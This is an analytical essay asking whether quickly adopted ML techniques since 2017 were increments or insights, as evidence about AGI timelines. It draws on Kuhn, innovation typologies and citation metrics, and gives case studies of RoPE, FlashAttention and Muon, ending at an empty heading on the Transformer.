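# Were the machine learning advances since 2017 engineering increments or conceptual insights?

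## What claim about fast and slow AI ideas is being tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) advances partly through more computing power and partly through new techniques, such as a different network design or a better training procedure. Researchers publish far more techniques than developers use, and the successful ones take very different amounts of time to come into use. Some ideas behind today's systems are more than half a century old but came into practical use only in the 2010s. Many techniques published since 2017 reached leading AI models within months.

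The difference matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. If AGI depends on ideas that today's systems lack, its date depends in part on how long such ideas take to get from a paper into a working system. People who expect AGI to take decades point to the older record, and people who expect it within a few years point to the recent one. A popular way to reconcile the two records is to say that the recent techniques are mere engineering and that deep ideas are as slow as ever. This is a claim about history, so it can be tested against cases with known dates.

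### How the systems work

Today's leading systems are large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce more of it. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the network, a computer runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats this many times. Once developers release the model, it normally stops learning for good. The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, as an open problem.

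Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. During post-training, developers adjust the model with worked examples, human ratings or problems whose answers software can check, so that it follows instructions and works through tasks.

Nearly all of these models descend from the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks read a text token by token and carried a running summary forward. The Transformer replaced the summary with attention, which lets each token draw directly on the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add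 up the values. The comparisons don't depend on one another, so chips can do them in parallel during training. But Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes four times as many. Much of the later work on attention tries to reduce this computation.

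Researchers count training effort in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, on hardware capable of about 85 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, they would take about five and a half days.

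### The argument and the reply

The dispute runs as follows.

1. Important ideas in AI have taken decades to go from first statement to practical success.
2. AGI needs at least one important idea that today's systems lack.
3. So AGI is probably decades away, even if someone publishes the missing idea tomorrow.
4. Objection: techniques published since 2017 have spread to leading models in months or a few years. The old pace has ended, and the decades no longer follow.
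5. Reply: those techniques were engineering increments, changes that improve an existing method while leaving its main design and purpose in place. AGI needs conceptual insights, ideas that change what researchers build, what they train it to do, or which problems they think solvable. Insights are still slow, so the recent record leaves the original argument standing.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks offers good evidence that AI ideas have been slow to develop. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) blames many bad predictions on people who jump between different time scales. He thinks a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. His main example is the neural network. The first computational model of a neuron dates from 1943 and the version that became standard from 1960, but neural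 networks took over image labelling only in 2012, and large language models followed about a decade later. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls that one of his own contributions to robotics took thirty years to start being practical. Wissner-Gross, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, put the average gap between an algorithm and the advance it made possible at about eighteen years.

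Brooks's neural network case is weaker than it looks, because the sixty years he counts cover a series of separate ideas. The series could take that long even if each idea was put to use quickly. The Transformer, for example, went from a paper to famous products in only a few years.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, concludes from this argument that although someone might soon discover a successor to language models, it is extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI within seven years. Seven years is also about the time between OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, and the models that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. The comparison is weaker than it first seems, because the 2025 models were not AGI either, but it does make seven years seem an odd choice for a confident cutoff.

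Some AI ideas have spread quickly. Grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several queries share one set of keys and values, appeared in a 2023 paper. Two years later, Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* called it the new standard replacement for the original form of attention. In February 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI built its model GLM-5 around a sparse attention mechanism from its competitor DeepSeek, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. DeepSeek had released that mechanism only the previous autumn.

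Brooks would presumably call these advances increments. He says that once a technology works in the laboratory, major tweaks "on essentially the same idea" arrive every six months or so. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar view from the size of the gains. He gives the Transformer great weight, but estimates that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have cut the training compute needed by a factor of less than ten. Byrnes says he wrote quickly and has never trained a language model, so the number is a guess informed by other people's experiments, though it is the kind of evidence the reply requires.

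### What the reply predicts

The reply works only if insights generally take longer to be adopted than increments. If they do, a larger share of insights than of increments should be slow. This can be tested by sorting techniques into four groups: fast insights, slow insights, fast increments and slow increments.

| | Fast (months to a few years) | Slow (a decade or more) |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineering increment** | Predicted: most increments fall here | Counts against: something other than depth caused the delay |
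| **Conceptual insight** | Counts against: a deep idea did not take long | Predicted: most insights fall here |

The reply that AGI will take decades because it needs an insight depends on the premise that insights are slow, so fast insights are the strongest evidence against it. One fast insight could be a fluke. But if fast insights were as common as slow ones, calling the missing idea an insight would give no reason to expect a long lag.

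Slow increments weaken the claim in another way. If a small, local change sat unused for twenty years, the delay cannot have been because people needed time to absorb a deep idea. More likely the change lacked a complementary input, which is anything a technique needs before it becomes useful, such as hardware, scale, data, software or a capable base model. If missing inputs delayed shallow ideas, they may have delayed the deep ones too, in which case depth isn't needed to explain the delays.

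A long list of fast increments would not confirm the reply. If every technique published since 2017 were a fast increment, the record would contain no insights to time, so it would be equally consistent with insights taking sixty years or six months. The comparison needs insights with dates, and someone has to classify them without looking at those dates. Otherwise, they could call a technique an increment because it caught on quickly, which would make the prediction true by definition.

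The objection has a problem too, because recent successes would look quick even if the typical idea were as slow as ever. A technique first published in 2017 or later and already in a leading model by October 2026 took at most nine years to get there. An idea from the same period that needs twenty years can't be on any list of successes yet.

### Where the lag starts and stops

Adoption lag here means the time from a technique's first public description to its first documented use in a leading model, unless another end point is stated. The choice of either date can move a technique from one column of the table towards the other.

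One example is mixture-of-experts, a design that divides part of a network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can hold more parameters without a matching rise in computation. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) credits it to a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues. The web explainer Acta Verum's *What a "MoE" is, and why every new AI model became one* traces it to a 1991 paper and treats the 2017 work as the modern, sparse version.

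The lag from 2017 is four years if the Switch Transformer, which took the design to a trillion parameters in 2021, counts as the first use in a large model. If the lag instead ends when most new large models use the design, it is about eight years, because Acta Verum dates the general switch to about 2025. ByteByteGo finds the design in every major open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the parameters) at the frontier in 2025 and 2026. Measured from 1991, the two lags are thirty and about thirty-four years.

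For the question about AGI, it is better to measure the time to an idea's first use than to its general use, because one developer who makes the missing idea work would be enough. General use also depends on budgets and on how quickly competitors are convinced. Brooks treats deployment at scale as a separate time scale, typically twenty years or more even for software, so his deployment figures are not comparable with the time to a laboratory's first use of a technique.

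Some techniques first become public in a leading model, so their lag to first use is zero by definition. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes one, a rule for scaling a network's initial parameters according to its depth. OpenAI introduced the rule for training GPT-2 in 2019, and it has since become standard. The lag of zero excludes any time OpenAI spent on the rule before publication.

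### Waiting for an idea and waiting for it to mature

An adoption lag starts when someone describes an idea, so it excludes the wait for someone to think of it. If AGI needs a missing idea, the time to AGI is the wait until someone conceives that idea plus the lag from its publication to its use. A forecaster can believe that lags have become very short and still expect AGI late because they think nobody has the idea yet.

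*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the two separately. For the wait it uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a state of affairs can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, if *a* years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the chance of waiting more than another three years for an equally important idea is 9/(9 + 3), or 75 per cent, and the chance of one arriving within three years is 25 per cent. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance within a little over five years. These figures are roughly the essay's, and each rests on a single interval, so they mostly reflect how little anyone knows about the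 wait.

The essay attributes most of the five-year lag between the Transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and argues that a new paradigm could skip this stage because the computing capacity now exists. This is more persuasive, but it assumes that the new idea would run well on the chips developers already own and that nothing else it needs is missing.

We can tell only in hindsight when the wait for an idea ended and the lag began. The missing idea may already be in an obscure paper from ten years ago. If so, the wait is over and a long lag is under way, but today this looks the same as if nobody had had the idea.

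### Why the evidence comes from published designs

Dating the first use of a technique requires knowing which techniques each model uses, and developers of closed models often don't disclose this. Tan and colleagues inventoried 59 releases from 14 model families and marked a design as undisclosed where the documents gave too little detail. Barnett drew his catalogue of 36 innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their training at length. He acknowledges that this misses whatever OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed for their own systems.

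This biases the documented lag upward for some techniques. If a closed laboratory quietly adopted a published method a year before an open model did, the documented lag is a year too long. Techniques that a laboratory invented and never published have no documented start date, so they are missing from the record.

Barnett's restriction to pretraining may matter more. It leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the later training methods that produced models that can reason at length. Byrnes considers both important and thinks efficiency figures cannot properly capture either. Both changed what developers train a model to do, so they are among the more likely candidates for the fast-insight cell.

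## What separates a conceptual insight from an engineering increment?

Training on human feedback and the later reasoning methods belong in the fast-insight cell only if they are insights, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Training on human feedback combines an existing language model with an existing learning algorithm, using a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. A sceptic could call this an adjustment to the training procedure, while someone else could say it changed the purpose of training from predicting text to giving answers people prefer. Both descriptions are accurate, so we need rules for choosing between the labels.

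### How scholars have sorted innovations

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn divided research into normal science and revolutions. Normal science builds on a paradigm, a past achievement that a research community accepts as its foundation. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn says that a paradigm must be unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity was one. Before Franklin, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters, and afterwards experimenters largely agreed on which experiments were worth doing. A revolution happens when a new paradigm replaces all or part of an older, incompatible one.

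Kuhn wrote in a 1969 postscript that a scientific revolution can be a small change within a community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people, and that outsiders may not notice it. For example, astronomers could accept X-rays as one more fact about the world, but for physicists who worked with cathode ray tubes, X-rays broke one paradigm and created another. Kuhn was correcting readers who thought he meant only upheavals like those of Copernicus or Einstein.

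Kuhn's test, applied to a machine learning paper, is whether accepting the paper would force researchers in the specialty it addresses to abandon their current work. The Transformer was revolutionary for researchers who were improving networks that read token by token, because it made much of that work unnecessary. It was not revolutionary for researchers who designed training algorithms, because to them it was another network to train.

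Kuhn's scheme has two classes. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) thought two were too few for manufactured products. They separated knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of its architecture, meaning how the components fit together. An innovation can change either, both or neither.

| | Links between components stay the same | Links between components change |
|---|---|---|
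| **Core ideas in the components stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Core ideas in the components change** | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

Henderson and Clark focused most on architectural innovations because these look minor but can ruin established companies. In the mid-1970s, competitors began offering copiers much smaller and more reliable than Xerox's. The new machines needed little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technologies. Yet Xerox took almost eight years to release a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark argue that a company builds its old product architecture into its routines, so it has trouble seeing which parts of its knowledge no longer apply.

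Xerox took eight years to produce a small copier, even though the company was expert in the field and the idea was not deep. The delay came from having to change so much of the product and the organisation together. This is only one case, and Xerox's competitors were quicker, but it is reason enough to score how much redesign an advance requires separately from how novel it is.

A reader can apply this scheme to a machine learning paper by listing the system's parts and checking which parts and which connections changed. Grouped-query attention is incremental because it changes one part and leaves its connections alone. It is also a drop-in change, since it replaces a single component without requiring a redesign of the rest. Training on human feedback is architectural because it connects mostly familiar parts in a new way. Henderson and Clark warn that their types are "matters of degree",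 and few techniques will fit one type perfectly.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg were more interested in what happens after an invention. Their *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) singled out inventions such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, which spread through much of the economy, keep improving for a long time and help other people invent things. It argued that the benefits of such technologies come slowly because many depend on further inventions by users, and neither the users nor the original developers can count on the others to do their part. Applying their approach to a machine learning paper would mean asking how widely the technique could be used and what users would still have to build. Whether the technique keeps improving becomes clear only years later.

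### Five properties to score

These schemes pick out different properties, and a technique can have one without the others. It is therefore better to score the properties separately.

Novelty is how far a technique's central idea is from anything published before it. Generality is the range of tasks and network designs to which the idea applies. The number of complementary inputs is how many other things the technique needed that were still missing when it appeared. Redesign is how much of the existing system a developer must change to use the technique. Size of gain is the improvement over the older method. For training methods, a convenient measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match the old one.

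Only novelty, generality and redesign bear on whether an idea is deep. Missing inputs are a rival explanation for delay, so a researcher who counted them as depth would find that deep ideas are delayed even if depth had no effect. The size of a gain doesn't measure depth either, because a careful adjustment to an old method can save a great deal of computation, and a new kind of network may perform worse than the old kind at first. If anything, a large gain should shorten the delay, because it gives developers a reason to hurry.

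### Measuring novelty from citations

Human judgements of novelty can be biased, so a computed measure would be convenient. One method is to look for unusual combinations in a paper's reference list. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) applied this method to 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields.

The method pairs up the journals that each paper cites and counts how often each pair occurs across all papers published that year. To estimate how often a pair would occur by chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the citation links between papers while keeping the number of citations that each paper gives and receives. The pair's z-score is the real count minus the average shuffled count, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. A positive score means that papers cite the two journals together more often than expected by chance, and a negative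 score means less often. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper then has a list of z-scores, and Uzzi and colleagues keep two numbers from it. The median measures how conventional the bulk of the references is. The 10th percentile measures how unusual the least common pairs are, and a value below zero counts as novel. A "hit" is a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations eight years after publication. Among papers with a highly conventional bulk and some novel pairs, 9.11 per cent became hits. The rate was 5.82 per cent for conventional papers without novel pairs, 5.33 per cent for papers with novel pairs but a less conventional bulk, and 2.05 per cent for papers with neither. The hit rate was thus highest for papers that were both conventional and novel, which is a problem for any scheme that makes people choose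 between the two labels.

The method would probably work badly for machine learning. Researchers publish mostly at a few large conferences and as preprints, so a paper that joins two ideas for the first time may cite the same handful of venues as other papers. A new training objective may need no unusual references.

Kuhn suggested in 1962 that a shift in what researchers cite might reveal a revolution. The disruption index is an attempt at such a measure. *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) traces it to a measure of technological change that Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. To compute it for a paper, take the other papers that cite it or any of its references, and sort them into three groups:

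- *F* is the number that cite the paper and none of its references.
- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

The disruption index runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it but never its sources, as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) explains. It scores −1 if every paper that cites it also cites its sources and no paper cites the sources alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) calls such a paper maximally consolidating.

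Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the paper and its sources, and 120 cite only the sources (*R*). The index is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. If another 1,800 papers cite only the sources, it falls to 40 / 2,000, or 0.02, even though citations to the new paper haven't changed. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (2019) notes that *R* is often so large that the index can distinguish only a few papers, and mentions dropping *R* as one remedy. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) adds that reference lists have grown longer and more numerous, which pushes scores down over time. Raw scores for ideas from 1991 and 2023 therefore aren't comparable.

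A more serious problem for a test of adoption lags is that researchers usually count only the citations within a fixed period, often five years. An idea that nobody uses for twenty years is scored on the few citations it collects in the first five. The index therefore partly measures how quickly people took up an idea, so it can't be an independent measure of depth.

### Do novel papers wait longer for recognition?

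A paper's reference list at least exists before anyone reacts to the paper. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used reference lists to test whether novel papers wait longer for recognition. They took 661,643 research articles published in 2001 and looked for pairs of cited journals that no earlier article since 1980 had cited together. Some new pairs are more surprising than others, so they weighted each pair by the distance between its two journals. Two journals are close if researchers often cite them alongside the same other journals. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 to 1, and a paper's novelty is the sum of (1 − closeness) over its new pairs.

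One paper in the sample identified how the epilepsy drug valproic acid acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, and the paper's novelty score of 6.89 put it in the top 1 per cent of its field. Wang and colleagues call papers in the top 1 per cent highly novel, and those with at least one new pair but a lower score moderately novel. The other 89 per cent of papers had no new pairs.

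Over fifteen years, highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds than comparable non-novel papers of reaching the top 1 per cent of their field by citations. Moderately novel papers had 13 per cent higher odds. Highly novel papers also had 15 per cent higher odds of ending in the bottom tenth rather than the middle.

Recognition did come late. When citations were counted for less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than non-novel ones to be in the top 1 per cent. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers were behind on counts of less than five years and had a clear lead only after nine. Much of the eventual success came from citations in other fields. Within their own field, highly novel papers were less likely than non-novel ones to be among the most cited for the first seven years, and equally likely after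 that.

These results support the reply's premise that new ideas are slower, but the delay is a few years, and the argument about AGI depends on a delay of decades. The moderately novel papers waited longest, so the delay didn't rise steadily with novelty. Citations also don't measure use, since a method can collect them for years before anyone builds a product with it.

Wang and colleagues may have underestimated the delay. To exclude trivial combinations, they counted a new journal pair only if another paper used it within the next three years, which could remove some of the ideas that were slowest to catch on. They report that their main results hold under other choices.

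Extreme delays seem to be uncommon. The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* describes a search through 450,000 articles indexed in 1980 for papers that received few citations for five years and then many over the next fifteen. It calls real examples rare, despite famous cases like Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which had little initial impact. But a search like this can't detect an idea that is widely cited but can't yet be used because a complementary input is missing.

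### Hindsight, circularity and grain

People who label techniques today know which ones succeeded, and success makes an idea look deep. Kuhn complained that textbooks present the past as a series of contributions to current knowledge, and he observed that historians who look closely find it harder to say when oxygen was discovered. Hindsight also affects how people judge the Transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" reported results mainly on machine translation in 2017, and a reader that year could have taken the Transformer for a faster and better translation system. It became known as the foundation of modern AI later.

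Raters can reduce this bias by working only from the original paper and the literature before it, and by scoring both the techniques that succeeded and those that nobody adopted. They can't remove it, because anyone who understands the papers well enough to score them probably already knows which techniques succeeded.

The scoring can also be circular. Even raters who know not to call an idea shallow because it caught on quickly can let the lag influence one of the scores. They may assume that an old technique lacked some input because nobody used it, or judge the redesign by how long it took. The scores then appear to show that deep ideas are slow, because the lag helped determine them.

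Kuhn faced a similar problem. He admitted that "revolution" and "extraordinary science" could seem to mean only "not normal science". He answered by listing symptoms of a breakdown in normal research, such as open discontent and a growing number of competing theories, that observers can recognise whether or not a revolution follows. A score for depth needs similar signs that are visible when a paper is published.

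The level of detail at which someone describes an idea is harder to deal with. The Transformer's main parts were already public. Researchers added attention to a translation network in 2014. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that deep networks are easier to train, came from image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, followed in 2016. Described part by part, the Transformer looks like a set of increments. Described as a whole, it looks more like an insight, because it dropped the running summary on which earlier language networks depended, and that changed what researchers built. Described more broadly, as one more neural network, it looks like an increment again.

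The lag between an idea and its use also depends on how broadly the idea is defined. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, used the Transformer. It came one year after the Transformer paper, four years after attention was first used in translation, and seventy-five years after the 1943 model of a neuron.

Describing some ideas more broadly than others can create a false link between depth and delay. A broad description tends to make an idea sound deeper and also moves its starting date back. People usually describe old ideas broadly ("neural networks") and recent ones narrowly ("grouped-query attention"). A table that includes both will make the old ideas look deeper and slower than the recent ones, whatever caused the delays.

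A reasonable rule is to judge the smallest change that a developer must adopt to reproduce a paper's result. For the Transformer, that change is the whole network, because attention, residual connections and normalisation were all available in 2016 and none had produced the Transformer's results alone.

### A scoring guide

The rater first decides from the definitions alone whether the technique is an insight or an increment. The rater then scores each of the five properties from 0 to 2 and notes the passage that supports each score. The rater keeps the scores separate because a total would mix depth with its rival explanations.

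| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | A variant of a published method with the same purpose | Known parts in a new combination, or a method borrowed from another problem | A mechanism, training goal or problem with no close precedent |
| **Generality** | One task or one narrow type of network | Many tasks within one family of networks | Several families of networks |
| **Complementary inputs** | Nothing missing at publication | One input missing | Two or more inputs missing |
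| **Redesign** | A drop-in change | Changes to several components or to one stage of training | A new overall design or training procedure |
| **Size of gain** | Less than 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times | More than 3 times, or a result the old method could not reach |

The cut-offs for size of gain are arbitrary, but this does no harm if the rater sets them before looking at any lags. An input counts as missing only if an informed reader could have named it in the year of publication. If researchers learned only later that a technique needed, say, far more data, the rater should record that input separately so that others can repeat the analysis with and without it.

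Grouped-query attention is fairly easy to classify. It is a compromise between the original Transformer, in which every query in a layer has its own keys and values, and a 2019 method in which all the queries share one set.

The technique is an increment because it keeps the existing purpose and main design. It scores 0 for novelty because it lies between two published methods, and 1 for generality because it suits almost any task but only networks that use attention. It scores 0 for complementary inputs because developers already had capable Transformers and suitable chips. It also scores 0 for redesign because the change stays inside the attention layer, although an existing model needs some further training to use it.

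The score for size of gain depends on what the rater measures. If eight query heads share each set of keys and values, the model stores only an eighth as many of them while generating text, which scores 2. The saving in training compute is small and would score 0. The paper's aim was to make models cheaper to run, so memory is the fairer measure. Raters should choose the measure based on the paper's stated aim before they look at the numbers.

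## Were the quickly adopted techniques cheap, local changes?

Three more techniques look like quickly adopted increments of the same kind as grouped-query attention. Rotary position embeddings give a Transformer information about word order, FlashAttention computes attention with less memory traffic, and Muon changes how training adjusts a network's parameters. Each appeared in a leading model within about a year. But the Transformer, chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning on checkable answers also spread quickly, and they are harder to describe as increments.

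### Rotary position embeddings

Attention matches tokens by their content, and this matching alone doesn't depend on word order. To account for order, the original Transformer added sine and cosine values, fixed for each position, to the numbers representing each token. Later designs had attention use the distance between two tokens, which is usually more useful than their positions in the text.

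Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) supply the distance by rotating the queries and keys. Take the numbers in a query two at a time and treat each pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) as a point on a plane. For a token at position *m*, RoPE turns pair number *j* through an angle *m*θⱼ:

*x*₁′ = *x*₁ cos(*m*θⱼ) − *x*₂ sin(*m*θⱼ)

*x*₂′ = *x*₁ sin(*m*θⱼ) + *x*₂ cos(*m*θⱼ)

The method rotates keys in the same way. Attention compares a query with a key by their dot product, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation doesn't change the lengths. If the query is at position *m* and the key at position *n*, the angle changes by (*m* − *n*)θⱼ, so position affects the dot product only through the distance between the two tokens. For example, the angle changes by 3θⱼ whether the tokens are at positions 7 and 4 or at 107 and 104.

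The usual angles are θⱼ = 10000^(−2(*j*−1)/*d*), where *d* is how many numbers the query contains. If *d* is 128, the first pair makes a full turn about every six tokens and the last pair about every 54,000. The fast pairs help distinguish nearby tokens, and the slow pairs help with tokens that are far apart in the text.

The Chinese researcher Jianlin Su described the method in blog posts in early 2021, and Barnett dates it to 3 February. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) followed as a preprint on 20 April. On the same day EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, published an explanation in English with its own tests.

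EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* shows how small a change RoPE is. The code takes about two dozen lines and slows a model by 1 to 3 per cent. The group compared three ways of encoding position in models of about 1.4 billion parameters. Models with RoPE learned about 30 per cent faster than those with learned position embeddings, and 10 to 20 per cent faster than those with an existing method based on the distance between tokens. The runs were short, at about 8 billion tokens each.

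EleutherAI then used RoPE in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Komatsuzaki, who proposed GPT-J, announced RoPE as one of "two minor architectural improvements". According to the announcement, the model dates from May 2021 and took roughly five weeks to train, so the developers must have settled on RoPE around the time of the preprint. But GPT-J only matched a mid-sized version of GPT-3, which was then a year old. In February 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, by Black, Biderman and colleagues, described a model with 20 billion parameters that applied RoPE to only the first quarter of each query and key, because this gave the best balance of quality and speed.

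The first leading model on record to use RoPE is Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. *Transformer models* (2023) dates PaLM to April 2022 and lists RoPE among its features. That is twelve months after the RoPE preprint and fourteen months after the first blog post.

RoPE is an increment by the definitions used here. Members of EleutherAI first asked how it differed from the sine and cosine position encoding of 2017. They answered that RoPE works on pairs of numbers and multiplies where the older method adds. Although the change was small, it turned out to be very general. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) applied it to speech within three months of the RoPE preprint, and *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of Transformers for language, images and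 3D data.

RoPE also took little computation to test. Barnett puts the original experiments at 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 27 hours on the hardware he lists. His catalogue also includes a 2023 paper that slowed RoPE's rotations to adapt it to longer texts, and that paper's experiments used about a hundred times as much computation.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention produces the same mathematical result as ordinary attention, so the model doesn't change. It saves time because modern chips can often calculate faster than they can fetch data.

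*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of memory on Nvidia's A100 chip. The main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and moves up to 2 terabytes a second. The memory next to the processors is about ten times faster, but each of the 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it. Most of the time ordinary attention takes is spent moving data to and from the main memory. For a text of *N* tokens, it writes an *N* × *N* table of match scores there, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights out and reads them again.

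FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory, and never writes out the full table. The weights for each token must sum to one, so it keeps a running total of the match strengths and adjusts the average as each block is processed. Suppose a token has three matches with strengths 1, 3 and 4, and the values to be averaged are 10, 20 and 30. The full calculation is (1 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 30) / 8 = 23.75. In blocks, the chip first processes the two weaker matches, gets an average of 17.5, and stores their total strength, 4. It then adds the third match: (4 × 17.5 + 4 × 30) / 8 = 23.75. The real algorithm also tracks the largest score so far, to stop the numbers from growing too large for the chip.

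Training needs the weights a second time, when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recalculates them from the stored totals, because this is quicker than fetching them. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Whole models sped up less, because attention is only part of the work. FlashAttention trained BERT-large, a language model from 2018, 15 per cent faster than the existing speed record, and GPT-2 up to three times faster than common implementations.

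Dao and colleagues had to write low-level code for the chip, because the usual programming tools don't give this much control over memory. Once they released it, other developers could substitute it for their existing attention code without changing anything else. Barnett dates the paper to 27 May 2022 and puts its experiments at 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, just under three days on the hardware he lists. *FlashAttention adoption*, a list kept by the method's developers, records that FlashAttention was in the core of PyTorch, the main software library for neural networks, within six months.

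Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) is an early documented use of Dao and colleagues' method in a prominent model, nine months after the method was published. Meta used only the part that computes parameter adjustments. A December 2021 paper by Rabe and Staats inspired the rest of Meta's attention code.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says the FlashAttention family "marks a shift in perspective" because it makes the hardware a central part of the design, which counts against calling FlashAttention a mere increment. That description is fair for people who write attention code, for whom FlashAttention may be one of Kuhn's small revolutions. But Dao and colleagues say they combined two "well-established techniques", and developers went on building the same models for the same purpose. FlashAttention is therefore an increment for the purposes of the AGI argument.

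Before FlashAttention, researchers had published many approximate forms of attention that needed far less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues note that many were no faster in practice and that they had not been widely adopted. Approximations can also make a model worse, and a developer has to train the model to find out. FlashAttention avoided this risk because it gives the same results as standard attention.

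### Muon

Muon is less of a drop-in change than RoPE or FlashAttention. It is an optimizer, the rule that sets the size and direction of each training step's change to the parameters. Most large language models used AdamW, which dates from November 2017. AdamW sets the step for each parameter separately, using that parameter's recent gradients (a gradient measures how much the error would change if the parameter moved slightly).

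Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as a unit. The gradient matrix, averaged over recent steps, is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others. It can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain the directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon sets all the strengths to about one, which leaves *UV*ᵀ, so that training also makes progress in the weak directions. Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates *UV*ᵀ by repeating a few matrix multiplications five times.

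The programmer Keller Jordan and several collaborators released Muon in October 2024. They tested it in a public contest in which entrants use eight chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and try to reach a fixed level of error as fast as possible. Muon cut the record time by a factor of 1.35. Each run took well under an hour, so anyone with access to one good machine could check the claim.

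Training larger models revealed problems that hadn't appeared in these runs. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported training a 16-billion-parameter model with Muon after making two fixes. It added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step so that they don't grow too large, and it rescaled the steps to suit matrices of different shapes. In Moonshot's experiments, the fixed version of Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW.

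Moonshot ran into a further problem while preparing Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. In a medium-sized trial, some of the match scores inside attention rose above 1,000, which can make training unstable. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the query and key parameters whenever the largest score passes 100. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and reported no sudden jumps in error during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. Zhipu AI's GLM-5, released in February 2026, used a version of Muon that handles each attention head (one of the parallel copies of attention in a layer) separately.

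Kimi K2 came nine months after Muon's release. The lag would be about three years if counted from 2022, when other researchers tried a similar optimizer with the slow, exact calculation. Muon is still an increment, since it changes how quickly a model learns but not the model's design or training goal. Even so, a first trial that takes little compute may be only a small part of the work of adopting a technique, as Moonshot had to find and fix faults that no one could have seen in a small model.

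### The Transformer

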